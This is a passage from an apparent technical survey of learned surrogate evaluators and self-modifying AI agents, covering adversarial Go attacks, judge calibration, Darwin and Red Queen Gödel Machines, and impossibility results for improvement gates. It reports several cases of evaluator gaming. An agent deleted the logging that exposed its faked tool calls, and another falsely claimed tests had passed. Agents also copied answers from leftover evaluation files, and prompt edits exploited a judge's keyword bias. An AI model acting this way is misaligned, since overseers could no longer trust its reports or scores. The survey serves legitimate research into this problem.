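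The models were small and of an older design, and the trusted measure was the distance between two probability distributions, not summary quality. The most useful practical finding may be a warning sign that doesn't require an oracle. With fresh data, the distance to the teacher fell along a straight line on a log-log plot, and hacking coincided with a departure from that line.

### Go programs and the searches they learned from

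The rules of Go determine who won, so a surrogate can be tested against an exact trusted evaluator. KataGo, the strongest public Go program when researchers attacked it in 2022, combines a neural network with a slower tree search that looks ahead through possible moves. One part of the network learns to predict the move the search would choose, and another learns to predict the winner. The network is therefore largely a fast copy of a slow process, and without the search it plays about as well as top professionals.

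In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to beat the Go program KataGo. The opponent could query KataGo's network but not inspect its weights, and it learned from games against a frozen copy. When KataGo's network played without search, the first opponent beat it in 99.9% of games by tricking it into ending the game early. The researchers added a hand-written rule against this trick, and that opponent then lost all 1,000 of its games. They next trained a new opponent against the patched program. It learned instead to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capture the ring.

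This second opponent won all 1,000 of its games against the unpatched network playing without search. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than any human, the opponent still won 97.3% of 1,000 games. Training the opponent took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, and it plays Go badly enough that human amateurs beat it. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning stayed above 99%, and it often collapsed only one move before the capture.

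More search helped KataGo, but at 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour even on high-end consumer hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games. The search relies on the network to evaluate the positions it reaches, so a blind spot in the network also weakens the search.

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions that contained such rings, and the resulting versions beat the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. They trained the old attacker further, using 8% of the computation that this defence had used, and its win rate against the defence rose from 0% to 92%.

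Their second defence alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The final program beat nearly all the earlier attackers but lost 81% of games to a new attacker trained with less than 5% as much computation. For the third defence, they used a different type of network, and the new program also lost to ring attacks. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the same ring. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against, but the networks did not generalise from one variation to the next.

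These results show that a fast model can be superhuman on average and still have large errors that a determined search will find, even after several rounds of repair. They are weaker evidence about how often an ordinary agent would find such errors, because the attackers were trained solely to beat one program and could see from the real result of each game whether they had succeeded. A coding agent does not have that goal, although selection for high scores can still lead it to such errors.

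### When surrogates carry over

In some tests, surrogates perform well on new inputs. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, measured how accurately a judge assessed a policy's answers while the policy trained. The judge is a 26-billion-parameter model that reads a solution to a mathematics problem and outputs the probability that the final answer is correct, without seeing the answer key. They adjusted its probabilities using 1,024 labelled solutions from other models, then froze it. The 1.7-billion-parameter policy trained on the judge's output for 100 steps, and the researchers separately checked its 25,600 answers against the answer key.

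A judge is *calibrated* if about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct, and likewise for other scores. The usual measure sorts the scores into bins and averages the gap between the stated probability and the actual share of correct answers. The gap was 0.074 for this judge and 0.141 for one built on the same underlying model that used ordinary next-word probabilities. The difference between score and truth stayed stable throughout the run. The policy's accuracy on a standard set of 500 problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, nearly matching the 76.9% from training on the answer key. Random rewards raised accuracy by only 0.65 points, so the judge's verdicts must have caused most of the gain.

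The judge was also tested on finding the first wrong step in a solution, a task it had not been specifically trained for. On a benchmark of 3,400 solutions, it scored 0.772 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.722 for a 7-billion-parameter model built for the task. This fits the finding by Gao's team that larger proxies withstand more optimisation. Size can't explain the better calibration, though, since the two judges shared the same underlying model. In reviewing earlier work, Agnihotri and Kapoor also note that judges that write out their reasoning are more accurate than those that don't, but produce much longer outputs.

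The evidence is limited because Agnihotri and Kapoor's company built the judge, the policy was small, and 100 steps may be too few for over-optimisation to appear. Agnihotri and Kapoor also regard the claim that their judge trains a better policy than an ordinary judge does as only partly supported, so it is unclear how much the better calibration mattered for the result.

Calibration can be poor even without a shift. *InfAlign* (2024) tested a reward model on ten prompts from its own test data, with 100 answers to each. The paper defined calibration differently, calling a score calibrated if it gives an answer's rank among other answers to the same prompt. On most prompts the scores differed significantly from the ranks, and by varying amounts, so the same score could correspond to different ranks on different prompts.

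The mathematics judge did worse when Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the policy only on 1,758 problems it had mostly failed before. The judge gave answers to these problems an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. The policy still improved, reaching 74.1%, compared with 75.3% when trained with the answer key. The difference was not statistically significant.

A shift in the mix of cases can cause this kind of overconfidence even if every case looks familiar. Suppose a surrogate approves 90% of good changes and 20% of bad ones. If 70% of all changes are good, an approved change has a 91% chance of being good. If only 17% are good, that chance falls to 48%. The surrogate is no worse at telling good changes from bad ones, but the company would need to know the new share of good changes to interpret the surrogate's approvals correctly, and it can't reliably estimate that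 share from the surrogate's own scores.

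## Systems that rewrite themselves under a fixed evaluator

An agent that edits its own instructions or tools creates another kind of shift, because each accepted edit changes the agent that proposes the next ones. The simplest arrangement keeps the evaluator fixed and lets everything else change. The best-known early design for a self-rewriting system used proofs instead of scores.

### From proof to measured scores

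*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving routine, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, known facts about its environment, and a utility function such as expected total reward over its lifetime. The searcher generates possible rewrites paired with proofs until it proves that making one of the rewrites now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is. The machine then makes that rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher as well.

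A system that keeps its current code can continue searching for a better rewrite. A rewrite that is provably better than keeping the code is therefore also better than waiting, and Schmidhuber concludes that such a rewrite is globally optimal relative to the axioms and the utility function.

The machine must skip any change it can't prove is an improvement. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a real machine also runs out of time and memory. This doesn't worry Schmidhuber, who argues that humans can't do much either when no proof exists. That argument seems too quick, since engineers accept changes every day because they pass tests. A proof also covers only the utility function as written. If that function leaves out something people care about, the machine can prove that a harmful rewrite is optimal.

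In 2010, AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a looser design, which he later called GOLEM, that keeps an external goal evaluator fixed while the system rewrites everything else. Goertzel concedes that this moves the hard problem to the evaluator. In the code-review case, a surrogate trained on the work of this year's agent would have to evaluate proposals from agents that don't exist yet.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, tested self-modifications instead of requiring proof that they would help. Nobody can prove, for example, that a language model will fix more bugs with a new search tool, because the effect depends on the model's training and on the task. Their system edits its own Python code, runs the result on a coding benchmark and records the score, while the language model inside it stays frozen.

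An agent with a high score may still produce poor descendants. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), a successor called the Huxley–Gödel Machine therefore rates an agent by the combined performance of all its descendants. Its designers proved that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, a system with access to the true value of this measure could simulate a Gödel machine. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the measure as an approximation to the Gödel-machine ideal. In practice, the system has to estimate the measure from benchmark scores, so errors in the benchmark affect the estimate.

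### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

On SWE-bench, a benchmark of coding tasks in existing Python repositories, a round goes as follows.

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few children, but every agent keeps some chance.
2. A hand-written procedure analyses the parent's code and benchmark logs and produces an instruction to add one feature, such as a tool that replaces a piece of text instead of overwriting the whole file.
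3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts another 50. If it then solves more than 40% of the 60 and ranks in the archive's top two, it attempts a further 140.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

An agent's benchmark score affects how many descendants it has, but a low-scoring agent can still have some. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored below their own parents. The system cannot edit the benchmark, the archive or the rule for choosing parents.

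After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the score on SWE-bench had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose 24 points on the 50 tasks used for selection (from 14.0% to 38.0%) and 16.5 points on the full benchmark (from 14.2% to 30.7%). Selection alone would produce some difference between the two gains, because a score of 38% on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 7 points and the top agent was probably lucky.

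Most of the gain still seems to be real. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score, although the search never used Polyglot. A newer language model raised the evolved agent's SWE-bench score to 59.5%, while the starting agent scored 19.0% with that model.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent wrote every change. That version improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off, which suggests that the accepted changes had made the evolving agents better at writing further changes. In another version, the system always built on its latest agent instead of keeping an archive, and one bad change made later improvements harder.

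In *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the system can also rewrite the procedure that decides what to change. Evaluation stayed fixed, as did the method of choosing parents in the main experiments. The score rose from 14% to a median of 34% over five runs on the 50 Polyglot tasks, and from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark. The two gains are nearly equal in percentage points, so selection inflated this result less.

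The same system evolved agents that predict whether a machine-learning conference accepted a paper. On unseen papers, their median accuracy over five runs was 71%, with a 95% confidence interval from 59% to 75%. An existing hand-built agent scored 63%. The starting agent scored zero only because its answers were in the wrong format. The evolved agents are surrogates for human reviewers. The researchers expected such judges to overfit, so they selected the agents on a separate validation set.

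None of these evaluators was a learned model. The coding scores came from test suites, and the paper-review scores from the conferences' recorded decisions. In a third task, where agents wrote reward functions for a simulated robot, the score came from the robot's measured behaviour.

### Ten rounds with a noisy judge

Benchmarks like these are fairly accurate, but a learned surrogate may be much noisier. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores even once leads to an overestimate of the chosen version's quality, and a self-modifying system repeats the choice and builds on every result.

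Suppose the company's agent proposes 100 edits to itself in each round. Their true effects follow a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1, so about one edit in six helps. The surrogate scores each edit as its true effect plus independent normal noise with mean zero and variance 9, and the company installs the edit with the highest score.

The scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.16, and the highest of 100 normal draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The chosen edit therefore scores

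$$-1 + 2.51 \times 3.16 \approx +6.9$$

Only a tenth of the variance in the scores comes from true effects, so only a tenth of the edit's 7.9-point lead over the average is real. Its expected true effect is

$$-1 + 0.1 \times 7.9 \approx -0.2$$

After ten rounds, the surrogate has reported a total improvement of 69 points, while the agent has become about 2 points worse.

This calculation assumes that the effects of the edits add up, that the noise is independent of quality, that the company installs the winner in every round, and that the quality of the proposals never changes. The reported total also assumes that the surrogate's error on each edit carries over to later versions, so that if it overrates a phrase in the agent's instructions, it overrates every later version containing that phrase. If the surrogate instead made a fresh random error each time, rescoring the final version would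 give −2 on average and reveal the loss. A trained network usually gives the same input the same score, so rescoring would repeat the error.

The outcome depends heavily on the judge's quality. With 100 edits per round, the loop produces no net gain or loss when the standard deviation of the noise is about 2.3 times that of the true effects. Because the noise is normally distributed, a larger search would also help, and with 700 to 800 edits per round even the noisy judge would stop doing harm.

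The least realistic assumption for an agent that writes its own edits is that its proposals never change. Suppose instead that each point the agent gains raises the average true effect of its later proposals by 0.2, and each point it loses lowers that average by 0.2. The table gives the totals after ten rounds.

| Variance of the judge's noise | Quality of later proposals | Reported change | True change |
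|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Constant | +69 | −2.1 |
| 9 | Follows the agent | +66 | −5.4 |
| 1 | Constant | +25 | +7.7 |
| 1 | Follows the agent | +38 | +20.1 |

The feedback multiplies both the harm and the benefit by about 2.6. With the noisy judge, the feedback more than doubles the loss but lowers the reported total by only 3 points. After twenty rounds the agent would be 39 points worse, while the surrogate's scores would show a gain of 104.

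An acceptance threshold would prevent this as long as the proposals don't adapt to the surrogate. In the first version of the example, an edit needs a score of 9 before its expected true effect reaches zero. A company that accepted only edits scoring at least 9 would install one in only one round in thirteen, and those edits would help by a little under 0.1 on average. But the agent may learn to write proposals that score higher without being better. If all its proposals score 3 points higher this way, about three rounds in four will produce an edit that passes the threshold, and the installed edits will do harm on average.

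### When the agent reaches the evaluator

An agent that can edit code may also be able to change the evidence the evaluator relies on. Zhang, Hu and their co-authors found this when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a fault in its language model. When its context became very long, the model sometimes wrote a tool call and its result as plain text without using the tool. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it hadn't run any.

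The researchers scored each agent from 0 to 2 on three tasks, depending on whether the fault appeared and whether the agent used real tools throughout. To detect the fault, they inserted markers whenever an agent actually used a tool, then checked whether the model had copied them into its own text. One agent scored 1.67 with a partial but genuine fix. Another scored 2.0 because it had removed the code that logged the markers, so the detector could not find them.

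This evaluator was a hand-written check, so the failure did not come from a learned model's errors. Hiding the checking functions from the agents did not prevent the failure, though Zhang and colleagues found that this sort of cheating was more frequent when the functions were visible.

In the production system mentioned earlier, the evaluator was a learned model, and the judged pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0% although the system got no better at finding defects. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) explains the rise. One language model rewrote the prompt of a second model that reviewed contracts, and a third compared the reviewer's explanations with those of human experts. The third model gave a lot of weight to certain keywords, and the rewritten prompt told the reviewer to begin every explanation with a fixed preamble full of them. Nothing in the history of earlier edits had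 pointed to this weakness, so the search must have found it through the scores alone.

The same set of systems also had failures unrelated to the judge's opinions. In early runs, agents read files left over from previous evaluations and copied the expected answers. One agent passed all 47 cases in a suite this way, but only 68.1% without file access. The cheating came to light because one case wrongly required the agent to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. No honest reviewer would do that, so the agent could only have got a perfect score by seeing the answers. Wahi now deliberately includes impossible cases to detect such cheating.

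A data-loading fault had also reversed some of the human labels, so an agent was marked wrong for correctly reporting missing tax clauses. The loop responded by deleting the tax rules from the agent's prompt. The agent lost a skill because the loop optimised against the labels; if the company had used them only to measure the agent, the fault would only have made the measurement slightly wrong.

Wahi also tried to improve a judge by repeatedly rewriting its instructions. This was a different judge, which rated the quality of 54 code directories from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of directories where its rating exactly matched the reference, and the average size of its error.

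| Round | Change to the judge | Exact matches | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score caps for memory leaks in server code | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Written verification steps | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score caps for leaks in interface code | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score, not after | 51.9% | 0.57 |

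Wahi concludes that rewording the rubric did not help, but that making the judge give its reasons before its score did, because a model that scores first tends to produce reasons that support the score. The explanation is plausible, but 51.9% is only 28 of the 54 directories, up from 25. Human experts had scored just 15 of the directories. The other 39 reference scores came from a model that Wahi had tuned to match those experts, so the table mostly measures agreement between two surrogates.

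The judge also overfitted. It reached 80% exact agreement on the 15 directories used to tune its instructions. If 12 of the 28 matches came from those 15 directories, the judge matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

To contain such failures, Wahi used mechanical checks and measured results to decide which edits to keep, with a language model only advising. In about fifty rounds, the checks rejected or reversed 13 changes. The advising model had approved six of these, but they lowered the measured pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%, so it evidently could not tell what they would do by reading them. In the largest suite, one optimisation run raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the training cases and 10.5 points on the held-out cases. Wahi considers this good evidence of a real gain, although the held-out improvement amounts to two cases out of 19.

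All of this evidence comes from one developer's systems, using one family of models, with mostly small test suites and single runs. It shows that these failures happen in practice, but not how often. The judges were general language models following written instructions, so the evidence also doesn't directly test a surrogate trained on a company's own verdicts.

### No gate accepts exactly the improvements

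*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic gate can be perfect for every possible program, so a better evaluator cannot rule out these problems in every case.

The current agent $p$ and a proposed replacement $q$ are programs. Let $J(p) = 1$ if $p$ eventually stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and let $J(p) = 0$ otherwise. The replacement is an improvement if $J(q) > J(p)$. A gate $V(p, q)$ is a program that always stops and outputs 1 to accept $q$ or 0 to reject it. The gate is *sound* if it accepts only improvements and *complete* if it accepts every improvement. By the theorem, no gate is both sound and complete.

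For the proof, suppose such a gate exists. Let $p$ be a program that always outputs 0, so $J(p) = 0$. Let $q$ be a program that runs the gate on its own code and does the opposite of what the verdict implies. On input 0, $q$ outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it.

To run the gate on itself, $q$ needs access to its own code, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists. Since the gate always stops, $q$ always stops too. If the gate accepts $q$, then $q$ outputs 0 and is no improvement, which contradicts the gate's soundness. If the gate rejects $q$, then $q$ outputs 1 and is an improvement, which contradicts its completeness.

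Much of this was already known. By Rice's theorem (1953), no program can decide any non-trivial property of what other programs compute. Once $p$ is fixed, being better than $p$ is such a property, and Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their result for gates nearly restates the theorem. Unlike Rice's theorem, their proof constructs the candidate that defeats a given gate.

They also extend the argument to an easier task, in which a program must pick an improvement from a list of proposals if the list contains one. Suppose the first proposal outputs 0 if the program picks it and 1 if it doesn't, and all the others are copies of the current agent. The program then makes a mistake if it picks the first proposal, and misses the only improvement if it doesn't. Adding randomness to a gate doesn't help, because a deterministic program could work through every sequence of coin flips and take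 the majority verdict. Hiding the gate's code makes the bad candidate harder to construct, but the candidate still exists.

The theorem has very little bearing on ordinary cases. For each gate, the proof produces one candidate that defeats it, but the gate could still be right about every change the company's agent ever proposes. Ordinary prompt edits don't run the gate and reverse its verdict. An agent that has learned to predict its judge comes closer to doing this, but it would also need some reason to behave badly after acceptance.

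Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve separately, since a gate that rejects every change is sound and one that accepts every change is complete. A Gödel machine is also sound if its axioms are true, and it is more useful than a gate that rejects everything. Moser's team show that any such proof-based gate misses infinitely many improvements.

The theorem does not cover gates that consult a person, because a person is not a program in the required sense. Moser and his co-authors take this as a reason to base some decisions on evidence from outside the loop. But this gap in the theorem does not show that people would do better, since a candidate that could predict the engineer's verdict could reverse its behaviour in the same way.

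### A score with a time limit

Perfect gates become possible if the score has a time limit. Let $J_T(p)$ be 1 if $p$ stops within $T$ steps and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. If the number of proposals and the time taken to generate each one are both limited, a program can run every candidate for $T$ steps and return the first that scores higher than the current agent. This search finds an improvement if any candidate is one, and it never returns a candidate that isn't.

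The self-referential trick no longer works because the search takes more than $T$ steps. A candidate that tried to run the whole search before answering would exceed its time limit and score 0.

This guarantee covers only the time-limited score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise that score while lowering the true score. Suppose the company runs 20 tests and counts any that pass after a time limit as failures. The first version of the agent passes all 20 tests, but only after the limit. Each update makes one test pass within the limit and breaks another.

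| Version | Fast passes | Slow passes | Failures | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 18 | 1 | 1 | 19 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In general, with $2k$ tests, the measured score rises from 0 to $k$ while the true score falls from $2k$ to $k$. None of the updates refers to the gate or is designed to deceive it. The true score can also fall more suddenly than in the table, since a single update could replace 20 slow passes with one fast pass and still raise the measured score from 0 to 1.

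With the time limit, the true score can never be lower than the measured score, because every test that passes within the limit is a genuine pass. A learned surrogate lacks this guarantee and can give a high score to a worthless change.

Moser's team recommend occasionally rerunning the tests with a longer limit, which would expose the loss. They do not say how fast the true score could fall if the agent adapted to the schedule of these reruns.

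### When a system outgrows its data

A self-modifying system may have too few verdicts from its evaluator, even if they are all correct. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies systems that learn to classify examples and can also change what kinds of rule they can learn.

Their main tool is *VC dimension*, the largest number of examples that a family of rules can label in every possible way. For example, the family of rules that classify a number by the sign of a polynomial of degree at most $d$ has VC dimension $d + 1$. If $d = 99$, this family can fit any labelling of 100 different numbers, even a random one, so a perfect fit to 100 examples is no evidence that the rule will work on new ones.

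Suppose the system may raise the degree by one whenever that improves its fit. Each step looks like an improvement, but without a limit on the degree, the system eventually fits its data perfectly whatever the labels are. Wang's team prove that such a system keeps the standard guarantee of learning theory if and only if the family of all rules it could ever reach has a finite VC dimension. The guarantee is that some fixed number of examples is enough to get close to the best rule in that family, whatever distribution the examples come from.

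The proof applies a classical theorem to this combined family. Limiting each version separately would not be enough, because even if every version were a single fixed rule, with a VC dimension of zero, a system that could move to any rule could still fit any data.

The paper's practical proposal has two conditions for accepting a change. The first is that the new version must belong to a family, chosen in advance, whose VC dimension is at most $K$. The second concerns the error rate $\hat{R}$ on a separate validation set, which must fall by a sufficient margin:

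$$\hat{R}(\text{new}) \le \hat{R}(\text{old}) - (2\varepsilon + \tau)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is large enough that, with high probability, every rule in the family has a measured error within $\varepsilon$ of its true error. The measured error may be too high by up to $\varepsilon$ for the old version and too low by up to $\varepsilon$ for the new one, so a measured improvement of $2\varepsilon + \tau$ guarantees a true improvement of at least $\tau$. The company can reuse the same validation set for any number of changes, as long as it fixed the family and the margins before looking at that set.

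The margin is expensive. With $n$ validation examples and a permitted failure probability of $\delta$, it is proportional to

$$\varepsilon \approx \sqrt{\frac{K + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

If the constant of proportionality is 1, a VC dimension of 100, a failure probability of 5% and 10,000 examples give a margin $\varepsilon$ of about 0.10, so a new version would have to lower the measured error by more than 20 percentage points. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 would take about a million verdicts. At an hour each, that is over 500 years of work for one engineer.

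These numbers describe the worst case over all possible distributions. Large neural networks often generalise far better than their VC dimension suggests, so a system that breaks the rule will not necessarily fail. The theorem also assumes that the examples come from one fixed distribution, but an agent that rewrites itself changes the proposals the evaluator judges. The verdicts in the validation set must come from the trusted evaluator. If they come from the surrogate, the rule guarantees only that the system gets better at satisfying the surrogate.

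Finally, the guarantee fails if the system can edit the gate. A system that gains from weakening the gate may propose to do so, and a second gate that guards the first would need protection too. Wang and colleagues do not claim to have solved this regress, but they suggest making the gate impossible to edit, enforcing it from outside the system, or requiring that every change to the gate preserve the limit on the combined family.

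## Evaluators that change along with the system they judge

A fixed surrogate's errors grow as the agent changes, so the company might update the surrogate as it goes. Also, once the agent has learned what scores well, its proposals all score about the same, so a fixed surrogate no longer shows which is best.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a search for agents that write scientific papers. The automated reviewer was tested on equal numbers of papers that human reviewers had accepted and rejected. When it was kept fixed, it eventually accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, after which no improvement in the writing could raise the score.

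Updating the surrogate is risky too. If the update relies on verdicts produced inside the loop, the surrogate can drift along with the agent. A higher score might then mean that the agent has improved or that the surrogate has become more lenient.

### One model as author and judge

The tightest version of this loop uses a single model as both the system and its evaluator. In self-rewarding training, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, a language model writes several answers to a prompt and scores them itself. It then trains on pairs of its highest- and lowest-scoring answers, with the higher-scoring one marked as better. In the next round, the updated model writes and scores again.

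In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) credit Yuan's team with showing that self-rewarding training can work, but warn that it may reinforce the judge's own biases. Chen and colleagues write more bluntly in their survey that self-rewarding loops "hack their own judges". They find that self-training works where answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and degrades where they cannot.

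Suppose a surrogate is biased toward length and scores a change as $q + 0.5\,\ell$, where $q is the change's quality and $\ell$ is its length, which the engineer doesn't care about. The surrogate labels pairs of changes using its own scores, then trains on those labels with the Bradley–Terry loss. If quality and length vary equally and independently, both weights grow in proportion, so the surrogate becomes more confident but its ranking stays the same.

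Now suppose the agent's proposals have come to differ only in length. The longer change wins every pair, so training raises the weight on length and leaves the weight on quality unchanged. Once the length weight has risen from 0.5 to 1.5, one extra unit of length adds more to the score than one extra point of quality. The score of a change with $q = 2$ and $\ell = 3$ has risen from 3.5 to 6.5, though the change itself is the same.

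A judge may also favour work that resembles its own. Earlier studies reviewed by Iacob and colleagues found that this *self-preference* correlates with a model's ability to recognise its own text and persists even when the model's own answer is worse. A company that builds its surrogate and agent from the same language model should therefore expect some self-preference.

### A world with 4,096 possible outputs

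In most experiments, researchers can't measure exactly how far a judge has drifted because they don't know the true score of every possible answer. *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play* (Sarr, 2026) uses a setting small enough to know every score. Each output is a sequence of four tokens from a vocabulary of eight, so there are $8^4 = 4{,}096$ possible outputs, each with a fixed true quality. The policy and the judge are small neural networks that train in turn, and the judge starts out partly aligned with true quality.

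Across five runs, true quality rose in the first round and then hardly changed. By the third round, the policy was producing almost the same output every time. The judge's ranking of the outputs matched the true ranking less and less, while the average score it gave the policy kept rising until the end.

Sarr then tried several ways of handling the judge. The table gives the average true quality at the end, on Sarr's own scale, and the rank correlation between the judge's scores and true quality.

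| Treatment of the judge | True quality | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Update after every policy update | 1.59 | 0.45 |
| Never update | 1.61 | 0.72 |
| Average several judges | 1.75 | 0.48 |
| Reset periodically | 1.77 | 0.72 |
| Update once per ten policy updates | 1.91 | 0.67 |
| Same, plus correction from a few true labels | 1.98 | 0.72 |
| Correct continuously towards true quality | 2.21 | 0.99 |

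Sarr mainly concludes that the judge should change more slowly than the policy. This conclusion is incomplete, because a judge that never changed did no better than the one that changed constantly. Some updating evidently helped, but the experiment doesn't establish why. The two best results also depended on true labels, which come from outside the loop.

This is a toy experiment published on a personal website, and it uses no language and only one small architecture. One bad run lowers the baseline's average, and Sarr reports the best of several settings for most treatments, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The experiment is useful because the gap between score and quality can be measured exactly, and because the gap appeared even in a small, simple system.

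### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces its evaluator

In biology, the Red Queen hypothesis is that species must keep evolving just to keep up with rivals that also evolve. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, first released in June 2026, applies this idea to the archive-based systems described earlier, whose evaluators stayed fixed. Each entry in its archive is a workspace containing agents that do tasks, learned evaluators that grade their work, and a meta-agent that can edit everything in the workspace, including its own code. The only things the meta-agent can't edit are the programs that run the search and record the scores.

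The search runs in epochs. At the start of each epoch, the system freezes one evaluator, which grades every agent until the epoch ends. Meanwhile, the meta-agents keep writing new evaluators. The system tests these on an anchor set, such as 100 papers with known decisions by human reviewers, but does not yet use them to score agents.

At a checkpoint between epochs, the system compares the current evaluator with the challengers. It doesn't use their raw accuracy. If an evaluator has matched the anchor $S$ times and missed $F$ times, the system takes the 5th percentile of the distribution

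$$\mathrm{Beta}(1 + S,\; 1 + F)$$

which describes how accurate the evaluator might plausibly be, given those results. An evaluator with 9 right out of 10 gets 0.64, while one with 80 right out of 100 gets 0.73. The second therefore keeps its place, even though its raw accuracy is lower, because ten cases are weak evidence. A tie also leaves the current evaluator in place.

After replacing an evaluator, the system deletes every score that depended on the old one. In the code-review case, it would delete the old surrogate's scores for past changes and keep the test suite results. When Iacob and colleagues kept the old scores in a control run, the new evaluator hardly changed the ranking of the agents, and the correlation with the previous ranking stayed at 0.90 or above.

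Deleting scores means the new evaluator has to regrade old agents. The system regrades an agent only when the search returns to it, and reuses the agent's saved output where it can. It also doubles the interval after each checkpoint. With a budget of 12,288 evaluations and checkpoints at 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 8,192, the system regrades at most 16,383 records. A checkpoint after every evaluation could require regrading about 75 million.

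### How much quality a replacement can lose

The comparison on the anchor set is only approximate, so the system can replace an evaluator with a worse one. Iacob and colleagues bound the damage. Let $Q(e)$ be the exact score of evaluator $e$ on the whole anchor set and $b(e)$ the system's estimate of it, and suppose that no estimate is off by more than $\eta$. If $e^*$ is the best candidate and the system picks $e_{\text{new}}$ because its estimate is highest, then

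$$Q(e_{\text{new}}) \;\ge\; b(e_{\text{new}}) - \eta \;\ge\; b(e^*) - \eta \;\ge\; Q(e^*) - 2\eta$$

The current evaluator is one of the candidates, and each candidate's estimate is within $\eta$ of its exact score. Since $e_{\text{new}}$ had the highest estimate, its exact score is at most $2\eta$ below the current evaluator's.

For example, if $\eta = 0.05$, the current evaluator could have an exact score of 0.80 but an estimate of 0.75, while a challenger with an exact score of 0.71 has an estimate of 0.76. The system would then promote the challenger and lose 0.09 in exact score, just within the limit of 0.10.

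If each evaluator keeps the same estimated score throughout the search, these losses can't accumulate. Every promotion then raises the estimated score of the current evaluator, so the last evaluator is at most $2\eta$ worse than the first. If the system re-estimates the scores at each checkpoint with new errors, it could lose up to $2\eta$ every time. More testing shrinks $\eta$, and if the system tests every candidate on every anchor case, a promotion always raises $Q$.

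This guarantee covers agreement with the anchor set, but not how accurately the new evaluator grades the agents' current outputs.

### Two more coding tasks out of 28

Iacob and colleagues added a learned code reviewer to the tests in DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks. The reviewer's anchor set contained both working patches and failed ones, which were hard to spot because they passed 91% of the tests on average. The best coding agent from the search that also used the reviewer solved 82.1% of the held-out tasks at low reasoning effort, compared with 75.0% for the best agent from a search that used only the tests.

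The difference on the 28 held-out tasks was 23 against 21, and each condition had only one search run. On Polyglot, the difference was three of 166 tasks (71.7% against 69.9%), though the search with the reviewer used fewer tokens.

It is also hard to see how the reviewer's verdicts could have produced the better DeepSWE agent. The system had replaced the reviewer three times before that agent appeared, and every reviewer except the run's last one accepted more than 80% of patches that failed the tests. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that those reviewers gave the search almost no signal. The reviewer may still have helped, because an edit made to improve reviewing could also improve coding. Most of the accepted code edits (83%) changed parts that the coder and the reviewer share, or changed both roles.

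The final reviewer was much better than its predecessors but still a poor judge. On 337 patches that it and an earlier reviewer had both judged, it accepted 19% of the failing patches, down from 85%, and 47% of the passing ones, down from 89%. The average of its accuracy on passing and failing patches was 64%, up from 52%. The improvement from promotion on the anchor set therefore carried over to the agents' own patches.

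An evaluator can also change on a schedule that people write in advance. In a third task, agents designed reward functions for a simulated four-legged robot, and the researchers placed an obstacle in its path that grew as the search went on. All five searches with the obstacle produced a robot that could jump, compared with three of five without it, although the search never tested jumping. The task used no learned judge, so drift wasn't a concern.

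### What acceptance by other learned judges shows

The largest gain was in paper writing, which has no test suite. The best writer from the Red Queen search had 40.5% of its papers accepted by a panel of four automated reviewers, compared with 21.8% for the writer from a search with a fixed reviewer. One reviewer on the panel came from the Red Queen search. Without it, the averages are 43.7% and 25.7%, so the gain doesn't depend on a reviewer that evolved alongside the writer.

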